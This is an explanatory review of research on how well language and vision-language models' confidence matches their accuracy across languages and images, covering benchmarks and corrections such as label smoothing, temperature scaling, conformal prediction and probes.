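*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests local knowledge with 1,064 questions in 11 languages. Native speakers wrote the questions using local sources on history, customs, beliefs, idioms and cultural products. Each question has one short answer that can be checked, and the models had to produce it without multiple-choice options. The best of 21 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 68% correct, and GPT-5.5 was second with 55%.

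The researchers also asked several models to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. When their stated confidence was above 90%, most were right only 20% to 50% of the time. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort was the best calibrated, though not the most accurate, and its ECE was still 34%. The ECE was 39% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 68% for Qwen3-Next.

A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. In the main test, Claude Opus 4.7 gave no definite answer to 39% of the questions and got 65% of the rest right. GPT-5.5 gave no definite answer to only 2% and got 56% of the rest right. Ranking the models by their overall share of correct answers would favor GPT-5.5, even though it answered 43% of all questions wrongly, compared with 22% for Claude.

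The MSQA calibration figures pool all 11 languages, including 151 questions in English, so they can't show whether calibration is worse in Thai than in English. Chen and colleagues' method of choosing questions also raises the ECEs. They encouraged the writers to try out questions on commercial models first. Reviewers then re-examined any question that GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 or Doubao had answered correctly in more than three of five runs, and could revise or replace it. This filtering removes many questions on which high confidence would have been justified, so even a well-calibrated model would look overconfident on the rest.

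## What causes the language gap in confidence, and what corrects it

A developer first trains a language model on a large amount of text, then fine-tunes it on example instructions with good responses. This second stage, called instruction tuning, makes the model more useful as an assistant. It also makes the model more confident, even in languages that the examples leave out.

In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three text models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on each of three instruction sets in high-resource languages. They tested the models before and after fine-tuning on GlobalMMLU, which has the same four-option exam questions in 42 languages. The last column of the table shows the effect of their correction, label smoothing. All figures are averages over the 42 languages.

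| Text model | Instruction set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Alpaca | 32.6% | 37.0% | 5.1% | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 2 | OpenHermes | 32.6% | 37.2% | 5.1% | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 | Tulu 3 | 32.6% | 35.9% | 5.1% | 18.5% | 4.3% |
| Mistral | Alpaca | 35.4% | 34.8% | 4.1% | 19.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral | OpenHermes | 35.4% | 37.2% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
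| Mistral | Tulu 3 | 35.4% | 39.1% | 4.1% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | Alpaca | 43.1% | 44.0% | 2.3% | 16.2% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | OpenHermes | 43.1% | 43.9% | 2.3% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | Tulu 3 | 43.1% | 44.0% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 3.8% |

Calibration got worse in all nine cases, while accuracy rose by less than five points or fell slightly. In Yoruba, which none of the instruction sets contained, confidence rose but accuracy stayed the same.

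Huang and colleagues conclude that tuning raises confidence with little or no gain in accuracy. This conclusion holds less well on their other test, MMLU-ProX, which has up to ten options per question in 29 languages. On that test, tuning on OpenHermes raised Gemma's accuracy from 13.7% to 25.3%, and two of the three instruction datasets slightly lowered Mistral's ECE.

Tuning also damaged calibration in English, where ECE ended up higher than the average over all 42 languages in six of the nine cases. Instruction tuning is therefore a good explanation for a model's overconfidence in Hausa, but it doesn't explain well why the model would be more overconfident there than in English. Accuracy did improve more in English, however. OpenHermes raised Gemma's accuracy by 6.8 points in English and 1.9 in Hausa.

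### Label smoothing

Standard training rewards a model for becoming more certain even long after it has learned to choose correctly. The loss on each token is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the right token $y$, and it keeps falling as $p_y$ approaches 1.

Label smoothing changes the target. Instead of 1 for the right choice and 0 for the other $K-1$, the target for choice $k$ becomes

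$$t_k = (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{1}[k = y] + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

and the loss becomes $-\sum_k t_k \log p_k$. With four choices and $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 0.925 for the right choice and 0.025 for each of the others. The loss is now lowest when the model's probabilities equal these targets, so a probability of 0.999 costs more than 0.925. In a language model, the choices are the tokens in its vocabulary.

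With OpenHermes and Tulu 3, smoothing reversed most of the harm to calibration, and accuracy changed by less than a point. With Alpaca it reversed much less, and in some languages it made calibration worse. After tuning on Alpaca, Mistral's ECE in Amharic was 14.4% without smoothing, 20.4% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 32.1% with $\beta = 0.2$.

The method's main attraction is that it needs no examples in Amharic or any other low-resource language. But it requires control of the training run, so users of closed models can't apply it. Huang and colleagues report accuracy and calibration error but not AUROC, so smoothing may have corrected the scale of the confidence scores but not their ranking.

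### Confidence learned from English examples

Another possible cause is that developers often train a model on a task in English and assume that its confidence will carry over to other languages. *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2023) tested this with five text models, all of them now old. Two of them, mBERT and XLM-R, can only mark the answer in a given passage, while mBART, mT5 and LLaMA 2 write it out.

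They fine-tuned all five models on English questions about short passages and tested them on the same 1,190 questions in 12 languages. The error rate was 33% in English and averaged 56% in the other languages. ECE rose proportionally more, from 7% to 18%. Much of what the models had learned transferred to the other languages, but their confidence didn't fall enough to match the drop in accuracy.

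The easiest correction is to fit a better temperature. Yang and colleagues fitted one on 10,600 English questions and another on only 3,000 questions in seven languages. For mBERT, the English temperature lowered average ECE from 16.4% to 6.3%, and the multilingual one lowered it to 5.9%. For mBART, ECE fell from 22.6% to 15.1% with the English temperature and to 10.2% with the multilingual one. Calibration also improved in Swahili and Korean, which weren't among the seven languages.

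The smaller set did better because it covered more languages, though for mBERT the English questions alone had already produced nearly all of the improvement. Using a single temperature for 12 languages is also a compromise. In English, mBERT's ECE was 7.9% with the multilingual temperature, compared with 6.7% with the English one. With a separate temperature for each language, Du and colleagues lowered the ECE of newer text models from 4.1% to 2.9%. Fitting either kind of temperature requires labelled questions and the model's probabilities but no access to its internals, and neither kind changes how confidence ranks the answers within a language.

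Yang and colleagues also tried changing the training data. They took about 10,000 English examples and added machine translations into Arabic, German, Hindi, Spanish and Vietnamese, for a total of about 60,000. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 60,000 different English examples.

| Text model | How it answers | Average ECE, English examples only | Average ECE, with translations |
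|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | marks the passage | 12.2% | 5.6% |
| XLM-R | marks the passage | 11.8% | 5.2% |
| mT5 | writes | 23.3% | 22.4% |
| mBART | writes | 35.8% | 32.4% |

Training with translations halved ECE for the two models that select their answers from the passage, but barely changed it for the two that write their answers. Current assistants write their answers, so the large gains may not apply to them. Training with translations also raised mBERT's ECE in English to 10.9%, from 3.7% when it was trained on English alone.

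This method needs little new labeling because translation turns English labels into labels in other languages, but it still requires retraining the model. Accuracy changed little for mBERT. Yang and colleagues measured calibration by ECE, which doesn't measure whether the new confidence scores rank answers any better.

Their label smoothing result conflicts with that of Huang and colleagues. Smoothing on English data cut mBERT's ECE in English from 6.8% to 1.9% but lowered the average over all languages only from 16.4% to 14.7%, which widened the gap between English and the other languages. The studies differ in models, tasks and training data, and either kind of result seems possible for a new model. Anyone using smoothing on English data to improve calibration in Swahili would therefore have to test it in Swahili.

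People who can't retrain a model can put worked examples in the prompt instead. Yang and colleagues gave the chat version of LLaMA 2 two solved questions in the user's language, chosen for their similarity to the new question. In Swahili, the share of responses that contained the right answer rose from 7% to 45%, and ECE fell from 46% to 28%. ECE also fell in Finnish, Indonesian and Korean, but it rose from 11% to 16% in English and from 12% to 24% in Russian. The method needs a stock of solved questions in the language, but not access to the model's weights. Because it can change the answers as well as the confidence, it could improve how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, which temperature scaling can't do. ECE doesn't measure that ranking, so these results don't show whether it improved.

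### What a fitted temperature leaves unsolved

Even two models of the same size can need very different amounts of correction. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested two text models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Jais, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic medical exam questions. Jais's developers had adapted it for Arabic. Mariya fitted a separate temperature for each model and language on half of the questions and measured the result on the other half.

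| | Qwen2.5, English | Qwen2.5, Arabic | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.1% | 43.0% | 36.9% | 30.8% |
| Mean confidence before scaling | 94.8% | 91.6% | 61.1% | 61.8% |
| ECE before scaling | 38.6% | 48.6% | 24.2% | 30.9% |
| Fitted temperature | 8.7 | 10.9 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| ECE after scaling | 6.8% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| AUROC | 73.4% | 64.6% | 60.0% | 57.9% |

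The scaling temperatures were very high, and both models needed a higher one in Arabic than in English. Before scaling, Qwen2.5 was more than 99% confident on over half of the Arabic questions but got only 52% of those right.

After scaling, Jais looked well calibrated in Arabic, with an ECE of 4.2%, but its confidence was close to 27% or 33% on nearly every question, about what guessing would achieve. The scores were therefore almost useless for deciding which answers to check. Among the 20% of Arabic answers ranked highest by confidence, 54% were wrong, compared with 69% overall. For Qwen2.5, the same selection cut the error rate from 44% to 10% in English and from 57% to 35% in Arabic.

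Mariya also found a possible source of measurement error. Jais often answered Arabic questions with an Arabic letter instead of A, B, C or D. The Latin letters held less than half of the probability, and counting only them changed the option that Jais appeared to choose for 35% of the questions. Accuracy and ECE barely changed, so the alphabet doesn't explain the poor calibration here. It could in another model, so researchers who read confidence from option letters should check for it.

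The comparison between Arabic and English can't isolate the effect of language, as Mariya stresses. The English test has more dentistry and pathology, and the Arabic one has more anatomy, chemistry and physics. They come from different exams, apparently for different stages of study, and about a fifth of the Arabic questions have more than four options. A machine-translated English version of the Arabic test exists and would provide the same questions in both languages.

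### Conformal prediction

Mariya also tested conformal prediction, which returns a set of options instead of a single answer. The method makes the set large enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%, without correcting the confidence scores.

It starts with $m$ questions that have known answers. For each, it computes how little probability the model gave to the right answer $y_i$:

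$$s_i = 1 - p_i(y_i)$$

For an allowed error rate $\alpha$, it sorts these scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $q$. The set for a new question $x$ contains every option whose probability is high enough:

$$S(x) = \{k : 1 - p_k(x) \le q\}$$

Suppose there are 99 questions with known answers and the allowed error rate is 10%. The threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, every option with a probability of at least 0.15 goes into the set. If the model gives four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two. If the model is worse in Swahili, the right answers get lower probabilities and the threshold rises, perhaps to 0.92, so the same four probabilities give a set of three options.

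The guarantee holds only if the new questions and the ones used to set the threshold are, in effect, random draws from the same pool, so it does not apply when a threshold set on English questions is used for Swahili ones.

Mariya set the threshold separately for each model and language, and the sets contained the right answer at almost exactly the chosen rate in all 24 combinations of model, language, error rate and scaling. (Researchers also call this rate coverage, but it isn't the share of questions that an application accepts.) However, the sets were larger in Arabic. At a target of 90%, Qwen2.5's sets contained on average 63% of the options in English and 78% in Arabic. For Jais, the figures were 86% and 89%. Picking options at random would reach the target with 90% of them, so Jais did barely better than chance. Two thirds of its Arabic sets were uninformative because they contained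 every option.

The 90% guarantee also holds only on average. Qwen2.5 returned a single option for 5% of the questions in Arabic, and that option was right 78% of the time. A user who sees one answer with a 90% guarantee would probably trust it too much. Coverage of the right answer also varied by subject and was 78% for surgery questions in Arabic.

Conformal prediction needs labelled questions in each language and a probability for every option, but no other access to the model. It doesn't improve ranking. Its advantage over a fitted temperature is that users can see when the model is uncertain, because they get a long list of options.

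### Do languages share a signal of correctness?

Most of these corrections need labelled answers in every language, and low-resource languages have few. If a model represents uncertainty the same way in every language, labels in one language might be enough to correct its confidence in all of them.

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, looked for such a signal in two text models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They trained a probe, a simpler relative of the detectors that Datta and colleagues used, to predict whether a short answer was right. It takes a weighted average of the vectors $\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}$ from each layer $\ell$ at the last token of the answer and turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

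$$\bar{\mathbf{h}} = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell\, \mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}, \qquad \hat{p} = \sigma(\mathbf{v}^\top \bar{\mathbf{h}} + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$, the direction $\mathbf{v}$ and the constant $b$, all from French answers. Kyriakou and colleagues then applied the probe to five other languages without changing it. For comparison, they also trained a probe on each language itself. These are the results for Qwen3 on MKQA, a set of general questions that human translators put into all six languages:

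| Language | Qwen3's accuracy | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, probe for that language | ECE, French probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 82% | 82% | 12% |
| Spanish | 18% | 82% | 83% | 20% |
| Russian | 13% | 80% | 79% | 16% |
| Polish | 16% | 73% | 82% | 24% |
| English | 26% | 70% | 78% | 22% |
| Japanese | 12% | 64% | 87% | 16% |

In Spanish and Russian, the French probe separated right answers from wrong ones as well as probes trained on those languages. In Japanese, it scored 23 points lower than the Japanese probe. The signal was present in Japanese, since the Japanese probe did better than any other, but the French probe failed to detect most of it. On a second test, built from exam questions, the French probe came within 3 to 8 points of the probe trained on each language, including Japanese.

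Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that ranking weakens as languages become more distant from French. The Japanese results on MKQA fit this well, but Russian did better than English despite its different alphabet. Like Zhou and colleagues, they found the most useful signal in the middle layers. Removing some of the later layers improved the probe in other languages, perhaps because those layers contain details specific to French.

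Calibration followed a different pattern: across all pairs of languages, Kyriakou and colleagues found that it carried over best when the model's accuracy was similar in both. A probe trained on answers of which 18% are right will tend to predict a similar share in other languages. Differences in accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen3 was exactly as accurate in Spanish as in French, yet the probe's ECE was 20% in Spanish and 12% in French.

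The probe's main advantage over simpler methods is that its confidence scores are closer to actual accuracy, rather than that it ranks answers better. The length-corrected probability of the answer, which needs no training, ranked answers better than the French probe in half of the six comparisons that Kyriakou and colleagues highlight (Spanish, Russian and Japanese on two tests). In Japanese on MKQA, its AUROC was 81%. Its ECE was much worse, between 56% and 62%, but these probabilities had not been recalibrated. Using the probe's French training labels to fit a temperature for them would have made the comparison fairer.

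The languages in this test all have plenty of text online. Datta and colleagues had much less success with harder languages, and their English-trained detector was barely better than chance in Bengali, Hindi and Urdu. A shared signal may exist mostly among languages that a model already handles well. Reading that signal requires the model's weights and labelled answers in at least one language. Where this method works, it can improve ranking as well as scale, since it adds information that the output probabilities may not contain.

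### Comparing answers across languages

Some of what a model knows seems to be available only in certain languages. *MKA* (Duwal, 2025) cites earlier work which found that a model may fail to use knowledge in one language that it can use in another. So a model may be sure of a wrong answer in Bengali but answer the same question correctly in Hindi. Asking in several languages and checking whether the answers agree could expose the error.

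Duwal's method does this in four steps:

1. A translation system puts the question and its options into six other languages.
2. The model answers each version.
3. The system translates the six answers back, and the method picks the one most similar to the rest.
4. The average similarity between that answer and the other five becomes the confidence, and the method withholds the answer if this is below a cutoff.

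Close matches get a weight of 1.5, so the confidence score can exceed 1. This score can rank answers, but it isn't a probability and would have to be rescaled before its calibration could be judged.

Duwal tested five text models on 200 exam questions in each of six languages, using high-, mid- and low-resource languages in turn as helpers. The table compares the best plain accuracy any model achieved with the best score from any combination of model and helper languages.

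| Language | Plain accuracy | "Effective accuracy" with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 24.5% | 42.0% |
| English | 62.0% | 71.6% |
| Indonesian | 43.5% | 52.8% |
| Swahili | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Japanese | 51.5% | 45.5% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 29.4% |

Duwal reports the Bengali result as an improvement of 71%, but the two columns measure different things. Plain accuracy counts right answers. Effective accuracy counts right answers plus wrong answers that the method withheld, and multiplies that share by the share of questions answered. A coin can earn a good score this way. If it withholds half of the answers at random from a model with accuracy $a$, the effective accuracy is

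$$0.5 \times \bigl[0.5a + 0.5(1-a)\bigr] = 0.25$$

whatever the value of $a$. That is already higher than the plain accuracy of all five models in Bengali. Those accuracies were also below chance, so the models were probably failing to give answers in a usable form. Duwal chose the cutoffs for their results on the same questions, too. The method may well help in Bengali, but probably by much less than 71%.

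The losses in Yoruba and Japanese are easier to interpret, because they occurred even though the scoring favoured the method there too. Duwal attributes the Yoruba loss to poor translation. The translation system scores 13.8 from English into Yoruba on a standard measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 37.9 into Swahili. The method also needs six calls to the model per question instead of one, plus translation in both directions.

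*CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) leaves the question in its original language and uses comments in other languages to check the answer. The text model answers, then judges three times whether its answer is true. It also writes comments on the answer in three related languages, three times in each, and judges the answer again in light of each comment. Comments can be wrong, so the method has to decide whether to use them.

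It does so by comparing two distances, both computed with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two distributions are identical. If $D$ is the distribution of the direct verdicts, $D_F$ the distribution after comments in one language and $D_0$ an even split between true and false, then

$$\text{direct effect} = \text{JSD}(D, D_0), \qquad \text{comment effect} = \text{JSD}(D_F, D)$$

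Suppose the direct verdicts are two "true" and one "false", and the comments change them to one "true" and two "false". With the smoothing that Sun and colleagues apply to the votes, the direct effect is about 0.003 and the comment effect about 0.014. The direct verdicts were split and the comments reversed the majority, so the comments count. If this happens in any of the languages, the final answer is the majority vote of the verdicts given after all the comments. Otherwise, the direct verdicts determine the answer.

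Sun and colleagues measured how often the model correctly chose whether to answer or withhold an answer in eight languages, including Chinese and Kannada. With the new method, GPT-4o made the right decision on 73.8% of exam questions, compared with 72.5% for an earlier method that always used the comments. The gain came from the four low-resource languages, which include Telugu and Kannada, where the rate rose from 66.0% to 68.7%. The rate was about the same in the other four. Across three models and two tests, the new method beat the best alternative in four of six cases. GPT-4o and the other models are now old, and a stronger model might write better comments or need them less.

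Adding comments to every exam question raised the share on which GPT-4o made the right decision from 68.5% to 72.6%. Choosing when to use the comments added another 1.2 points, so most of the benefit came from the comments themselves.

Both methods work on closed models because they need only the text of the answers. Sun and colleagues call theirs training-free, though they used 100 held-out questions to choose the related languages. Their method returns a decision instead of a confidence score, so it can help separate right answers from wrong ones but gives no score to recalibrate. By their count, it takes ten requests per question, while a version with comments only in the user's own language takes four. On a test of common sense, GPT-4o made the right decision 74.9% of the time with the four-request version and 75.4% with the full one.

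## How vision-language models' confidence behaves when there is an image

A VLM can answer a question about a photograph wrongly because it misread the image, or because it read the image correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. At the market stall, a model that takes the cassava for sweet potatoes has misread the image. A model that correctly reads a price of 2,500 shillings a kilo but answers that 10,000 shillings will buy five kilos has made a reasoning error. If a model reports 90% confidence in both cases, the user can't tell from the number whether to take a sharper photo or redo the calculation.

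A person can check the sum by reading the model's written reasoning, but has to look at the picture to check the description. *VL-Calibration* adds that VLMs often answer from associations learned from text, so a model may be confident in an answer because it is usually right for that kind of question, regardless of what the picture shows.

Researchers have measured VLM confidence across many models, tasks and kinds of image, but mostly in English or without separating results by language.

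### The confidence that VLMs state

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, had VLMs reason step by step, answer, and state a confidence from 0% to 100%. Their prompts were in English, and they didn't compare languages. The tests included university-level questions with images (MMMU-Pro), factual questions about pictures (Visual SimpleQA) and maths problems with diagrams (MathVision). These are the results for seven of the ten models in their main comparison:

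| VLM | Trained to reason | Accuracy, MMMU-Pro | ECE, MMMU-Pro | ECE, Visual SimpleQA | ECE, MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | with images | 73.7% | 4.7% | 8.5% | 11.1% |
| o4-mini | with images | 68.7% | 17.4% | 6.9% | 32.7% |
| o1 | in text | 70.4% | 24.5% | 14.5% | 44.7% |
| Skywork-R1V2 (38 billion) | in text | 55.2% | 31.2% | 36.5% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 65.0% | 32.1% | 27.5% | 53.5% |
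| Qwen2.5-VL (72 billion) | no | 53.8% | 39.2% | 37.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) | no | 38.7% | 49.6% | 25.2% | 66.0% |

GPT-4.1's confidence scores on MMMU-Pro were only slightly better calibrated than if it had stated 100% every time, which would have given an ECE of 35%. OpenAI's o3 was far better calibrated. Accuracy can't explain the difference, because o1 was only three points less accurate than o3 but had five times its ECE.

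Xuan and colleagues attribute o3's advantage over o1 to its training to use the image while it reasons, whereas o1 reasons only in text. That is plausible, but only two of their models had such training, both from OpenAI, which hasn't published how it trained them. The other one, o4-mini, was much closer to o1 than to o3 on MathVision. Something in o3's training clearly helped, but it may not have been learning to reason with images.

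Xuan and colleagues' results on MathVista, one of their maths tests, probably deserve less weight. All ten models, including o3, scored between 43% and 50%, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B scored 68% on the same test in *VL-Calibration*. Xuan and colleagues may have marked some right answers as wrong, which would make every model look more overconfident than it was.

In their most useful comparison for separating seeing from reasoning, they gave the models the same problem as text and as a picture. A function, for example, appeared once as an equation and once as a graph. On maths problems, the larger Qwen2.5-VL had an ECE of 0.8% with text and 35.3% with pictures, while GPT-4.1 had 0.7% and 11.1%. Across all four subjects, which included chess, GPT-4.1's ECE rose from 13.1% with text to 21.6% with pictures. Only o3 was better calibrated with pictures, with an ECE of 3.7% compared with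 8.1% for text. Good calibration on text therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on images, even for the same model and the same problem.

Accuracy and calibration also got worse, even for o3 and o4-mini, when Xuan and colleagues printed the whole MMMU-Pro question in the image instead of giving it as text.

A more direct test is to spoil the picture. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026), researchers added more and more noise to the parts of an image that held the key information. Accuracy fell sharply, but mean confidence barely moved. (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model, a broader term that covers VLMs.)

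Newer commercial models can still be badly miscalibrated. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) had four of them judge whether images of the kind used as legal evidence were real or synthetic. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it gave a confidence of 5, but only 29% when it gave a 7, which it did much more often. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 72% to 55%. Yet when the researchers combined each verdict and its confidence into one score for how synthetic an image looked, three of the four models ranked the images better than people did. Both results could occur if a model called most images real with high confidence, but was slightly less confident when the image was synthetic. Its answers would then help separate real images from synthetic ones, but a user who trusted the most confident answers would do badly.

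### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

A single confidence rating can mix two sources of error, so Xuan and colleagues asked the model for two ratings, using only prompts. The model first describes the picture and rates its confidence in the description, then solves the problem and states a final confidence with the first rating in view. On problems in picture form, this lowered the larger Qwen2.5-VL's ECE from 43.1% to 36.5% and raised its accuracy from 53.7% to 57.0%. For an overconfident model, a gain of about three points in accuracy lowers ECE by about three points even if confidence stays the same, so as much as half of the improvement may have come from better answers.

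*VL-Calibration* goes further and trains the model to give a visual score and a reasoning score. Training the reasoning score is fairly easy, because the problems have known answers. The visual score is harder, since nobody has labelled whether each of the model's descriptions is correct. The developers therefore estimate how certain the model is about what it sees:

$$S_{\text{vis}} = \log D - \log H$$

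Here $D$ is how much the model's token probabilities change when random patches covering 80% of the image are hidden. If they barely change, the description depended little on the image. The average entropy of the description, $H$, is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible words. The estimate is therefore high when the description depends on the image and the model puts most of its probability on a few words.

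During training, the model earns a reward $R$ for each attempt:

$$R = \lambda_1 y - \lambda_2 (\Phi - y)^2 - \lambda_3 (c_{\text{vis}} - \tilde{S}_{\text{vis}})^2$$

The first term rewards a correct answer ($y = 1$). The second penalizes the distance between the combined confidence $\Phi$ and the outcome, as in the Brier score. The third pulls the visual score $c_{\text{vis}}$ towards the estimate, which is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights $\lambda$ balance the terms.

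The developers trained on 12,000 problems and tested on 13 benchmarks, mostly maths and science. They did not compare languages. The middle column shows the strongest of the earlier methods that they ran on the same models.

| | Before training | Best earlier method | VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, accuracy | 51.6% | 70.4% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, ECE | 42.1% | 16.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, AUROC | 52.4% | 69.4% | 76.3% |
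| Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy | 61.0% | 73.1% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ECE | 40.1% | 17.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, AUROC | 55.3% | 67.0% | 76.4% |

(The paper's text gives 20.4% as the 8B model's starting ECE, but its 13 separate results average 40.1%.)

The smaller model's accuracy rose by 21 points, which would have roughly halved its ECE even if its confidence had stayed the same. The improvement in AUROC is stronger evidence that the confidence scores themselves improved, because before training they were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On MMMU-Pro, however, the smaller model still had an ECE of 33.5%.

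The visual score also has a weakness that more training wouldn't remove. A model can rely heavily on the picture, confidently answer "sweet potatoes", and be wrong. The estimate would still be high, and training would raise the visual score to match.

### What a low ECE can hide

The training in *VL-Calibration* was meant to tie each confidence score to the part of the answer it describes. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* tested whether it does by comparing Qwen3-VL before and after this training, using only English prompts, and found that the stated confidence depends little on what the model has written.

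First, they replaced one part of the model's response (the image description, the reasoning or the answer) with an alternative and kept the rest. They then measured how much the probabilities of the confidence scores shifted, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and counted a shift of 0.1 or less as almost no change. For the untrained 4B model, replacing the image description had almost no effect about 40% of the time, compared with 82% to 90% after training. Replacing the answer had almost no effect 58% to 72% of the time before training and 78% to 89% after.

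The comparison before and after training isn't quite fair. The trained model gives two scores, and the measured shift is the average of the shifts in both, so if a false visual detail moved only the visual score, the measured shift would be half as large. Two alternative descriptions can also be equally good, and then confidence shouldn't change.

To deal with that problem, the researchers ran a second test using good and bad versions of each part, where the bad version contained exactly one error, such as a wrong count or colour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the untrained 4B model's confidence was on average only 0.06 higher for the good version than for the bad one, and 0.05 higher after training. The gap was smallest for errors in the visual description.

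Hiding the model's whole response from it before it gave its confidence also had little effect. The untrained 4B model's confidence fell by 0.04 on average, and the trained model's rose by 0.01. More than half of the trained model's responses expressed doubt with phrases like "wait" or "let me recheck", but its confidence did not consistently drop after them.

Such a model may have a low ECE because it has learned how often it succeeds on each kind of question. Suppose a test has 50 easy diagrams, on which a model is right 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, on which it is right 50% of the time. If the model states a confidence of 0.9 for every easy diagram and 0.5 for every hard one, without checking any of its answers, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.74, close to the 0.76 that *VL-Calibration* achieved.

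An operator could still use this kind of confidence to send hard diagrams to a person, but can't use it to find an easy diagram that the model happened to misread. It may also be unreliable when the questions change. For example, a model that learned its success rates from questions in English might be just as confident on the same questions in Swahili, even if it answered more of them wrongly.

The evidence comes mainly from maths problems and from models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. An untrained InternVL model of similar size gave similar results, but it contains a Qwen-family language model, so it isn't a fully independent check.

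### Token probabilities after step-by-step reasoning

Measuring confidence from token probabilities avoids relying on the confidence a model states, but the results can be just as uninformative. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 everyday questions about photographs. Its mean confidence was 0.999, but only 55.6% of its answers were right. No answer had a confidence below 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted every wrong answer.

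Reasoning can make a VLM's confidence less reliable. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested four open VLMs with and without an instruction to reason step by step, as well as a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason. They didn't compare languages. They measured how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones using the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 when the ranking is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse than chance. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista.

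| | No reasoning | Told to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Ranking by token probability of the answer | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Ranking by p(True) | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Ranking by agreement among ten samples | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Reasoning improved the answers but made their token probabilities nearly useless for judging whether an answer was right. Welch and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning text that precedes the answer. In one of their examples, the correct length is 2 inches, but the model's reasoning gradually settles on 3. That text makes "3" by far the most likely next token when the model writes its final answer. The high probability shows only that the answer matches the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is right.

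To test this explanation, they masked every mention of the eventual answer in the reasoning and recomputed the answer's probability, keeping the answer the same. On questions about photographs that need outside knowledge, the ranking score had fallen from 0.50 without reasoning to 0.14 with it, and masking raised it to 0.48. Masking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21. The result was less clear on MathVista, where masking random words did a lot of damage, perhaps because it broke the steps of the calculation. The length of the reasoning doesn't explain the effect, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence.

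Agreement among samples stays more reliable because each sample starts again from the image and the question. If the picture is ambiguous, the model may answer 2 inches in one sample and 3 in another, even if it gives each answer a probability of 0.99. The exception was a test of recognizing cat and dog breeds, where reasoning lowered accuracy slightly and agreement ranked answers only half as well as before. Measuring agreement also takes a lot of compute, since ten samples require ten full rounds of reasoning, but the samples can run at the same time, and fewer samples still give a usable score.

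The best method for estimating a model's uncertainty also depends on the length of its answer. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, compared methods on 12 open VLMs with 2 to 72 billion parameters, again without comparing languages. For short answers, entropy over the next token worked almost as well as the best method, with an AUROC of 75%, when measured in an extra run with more randomness. At the low randomness used to generate the answers, it reached only 62%. For one-sentence answers, p(True) was best, at 72%. For longer answers, the best method compared the meanings of ten samples and reached 74%, though p(True) did better than that in the largest models.

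If an operator tolerates 20% errors among accepted answers, the best single method accepts 46% of the questions on average. A method that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would accept about three quarters, because the models answered 61% of the questions correctly.

### Model size and medical images

In medicine, an overconfident answer can lead a doctor to skip a test. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of eight open VLMs on visual question answering (VQA) about X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. They measured confidence as the agreement among 20 sampled answers. One of their three datasets is bilingual, but they used only its English questions.

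| VLM | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (2 billion) | 56% | 86% | 30 points |
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion) | 61% | 94% | 34 points |
| Qwen3-VL (32 billion) | 65% | 95% | 30 points |
| InternVL3 (2 billion) | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| InternVL3 (8 billion) | 62% | 81% | 19 points |
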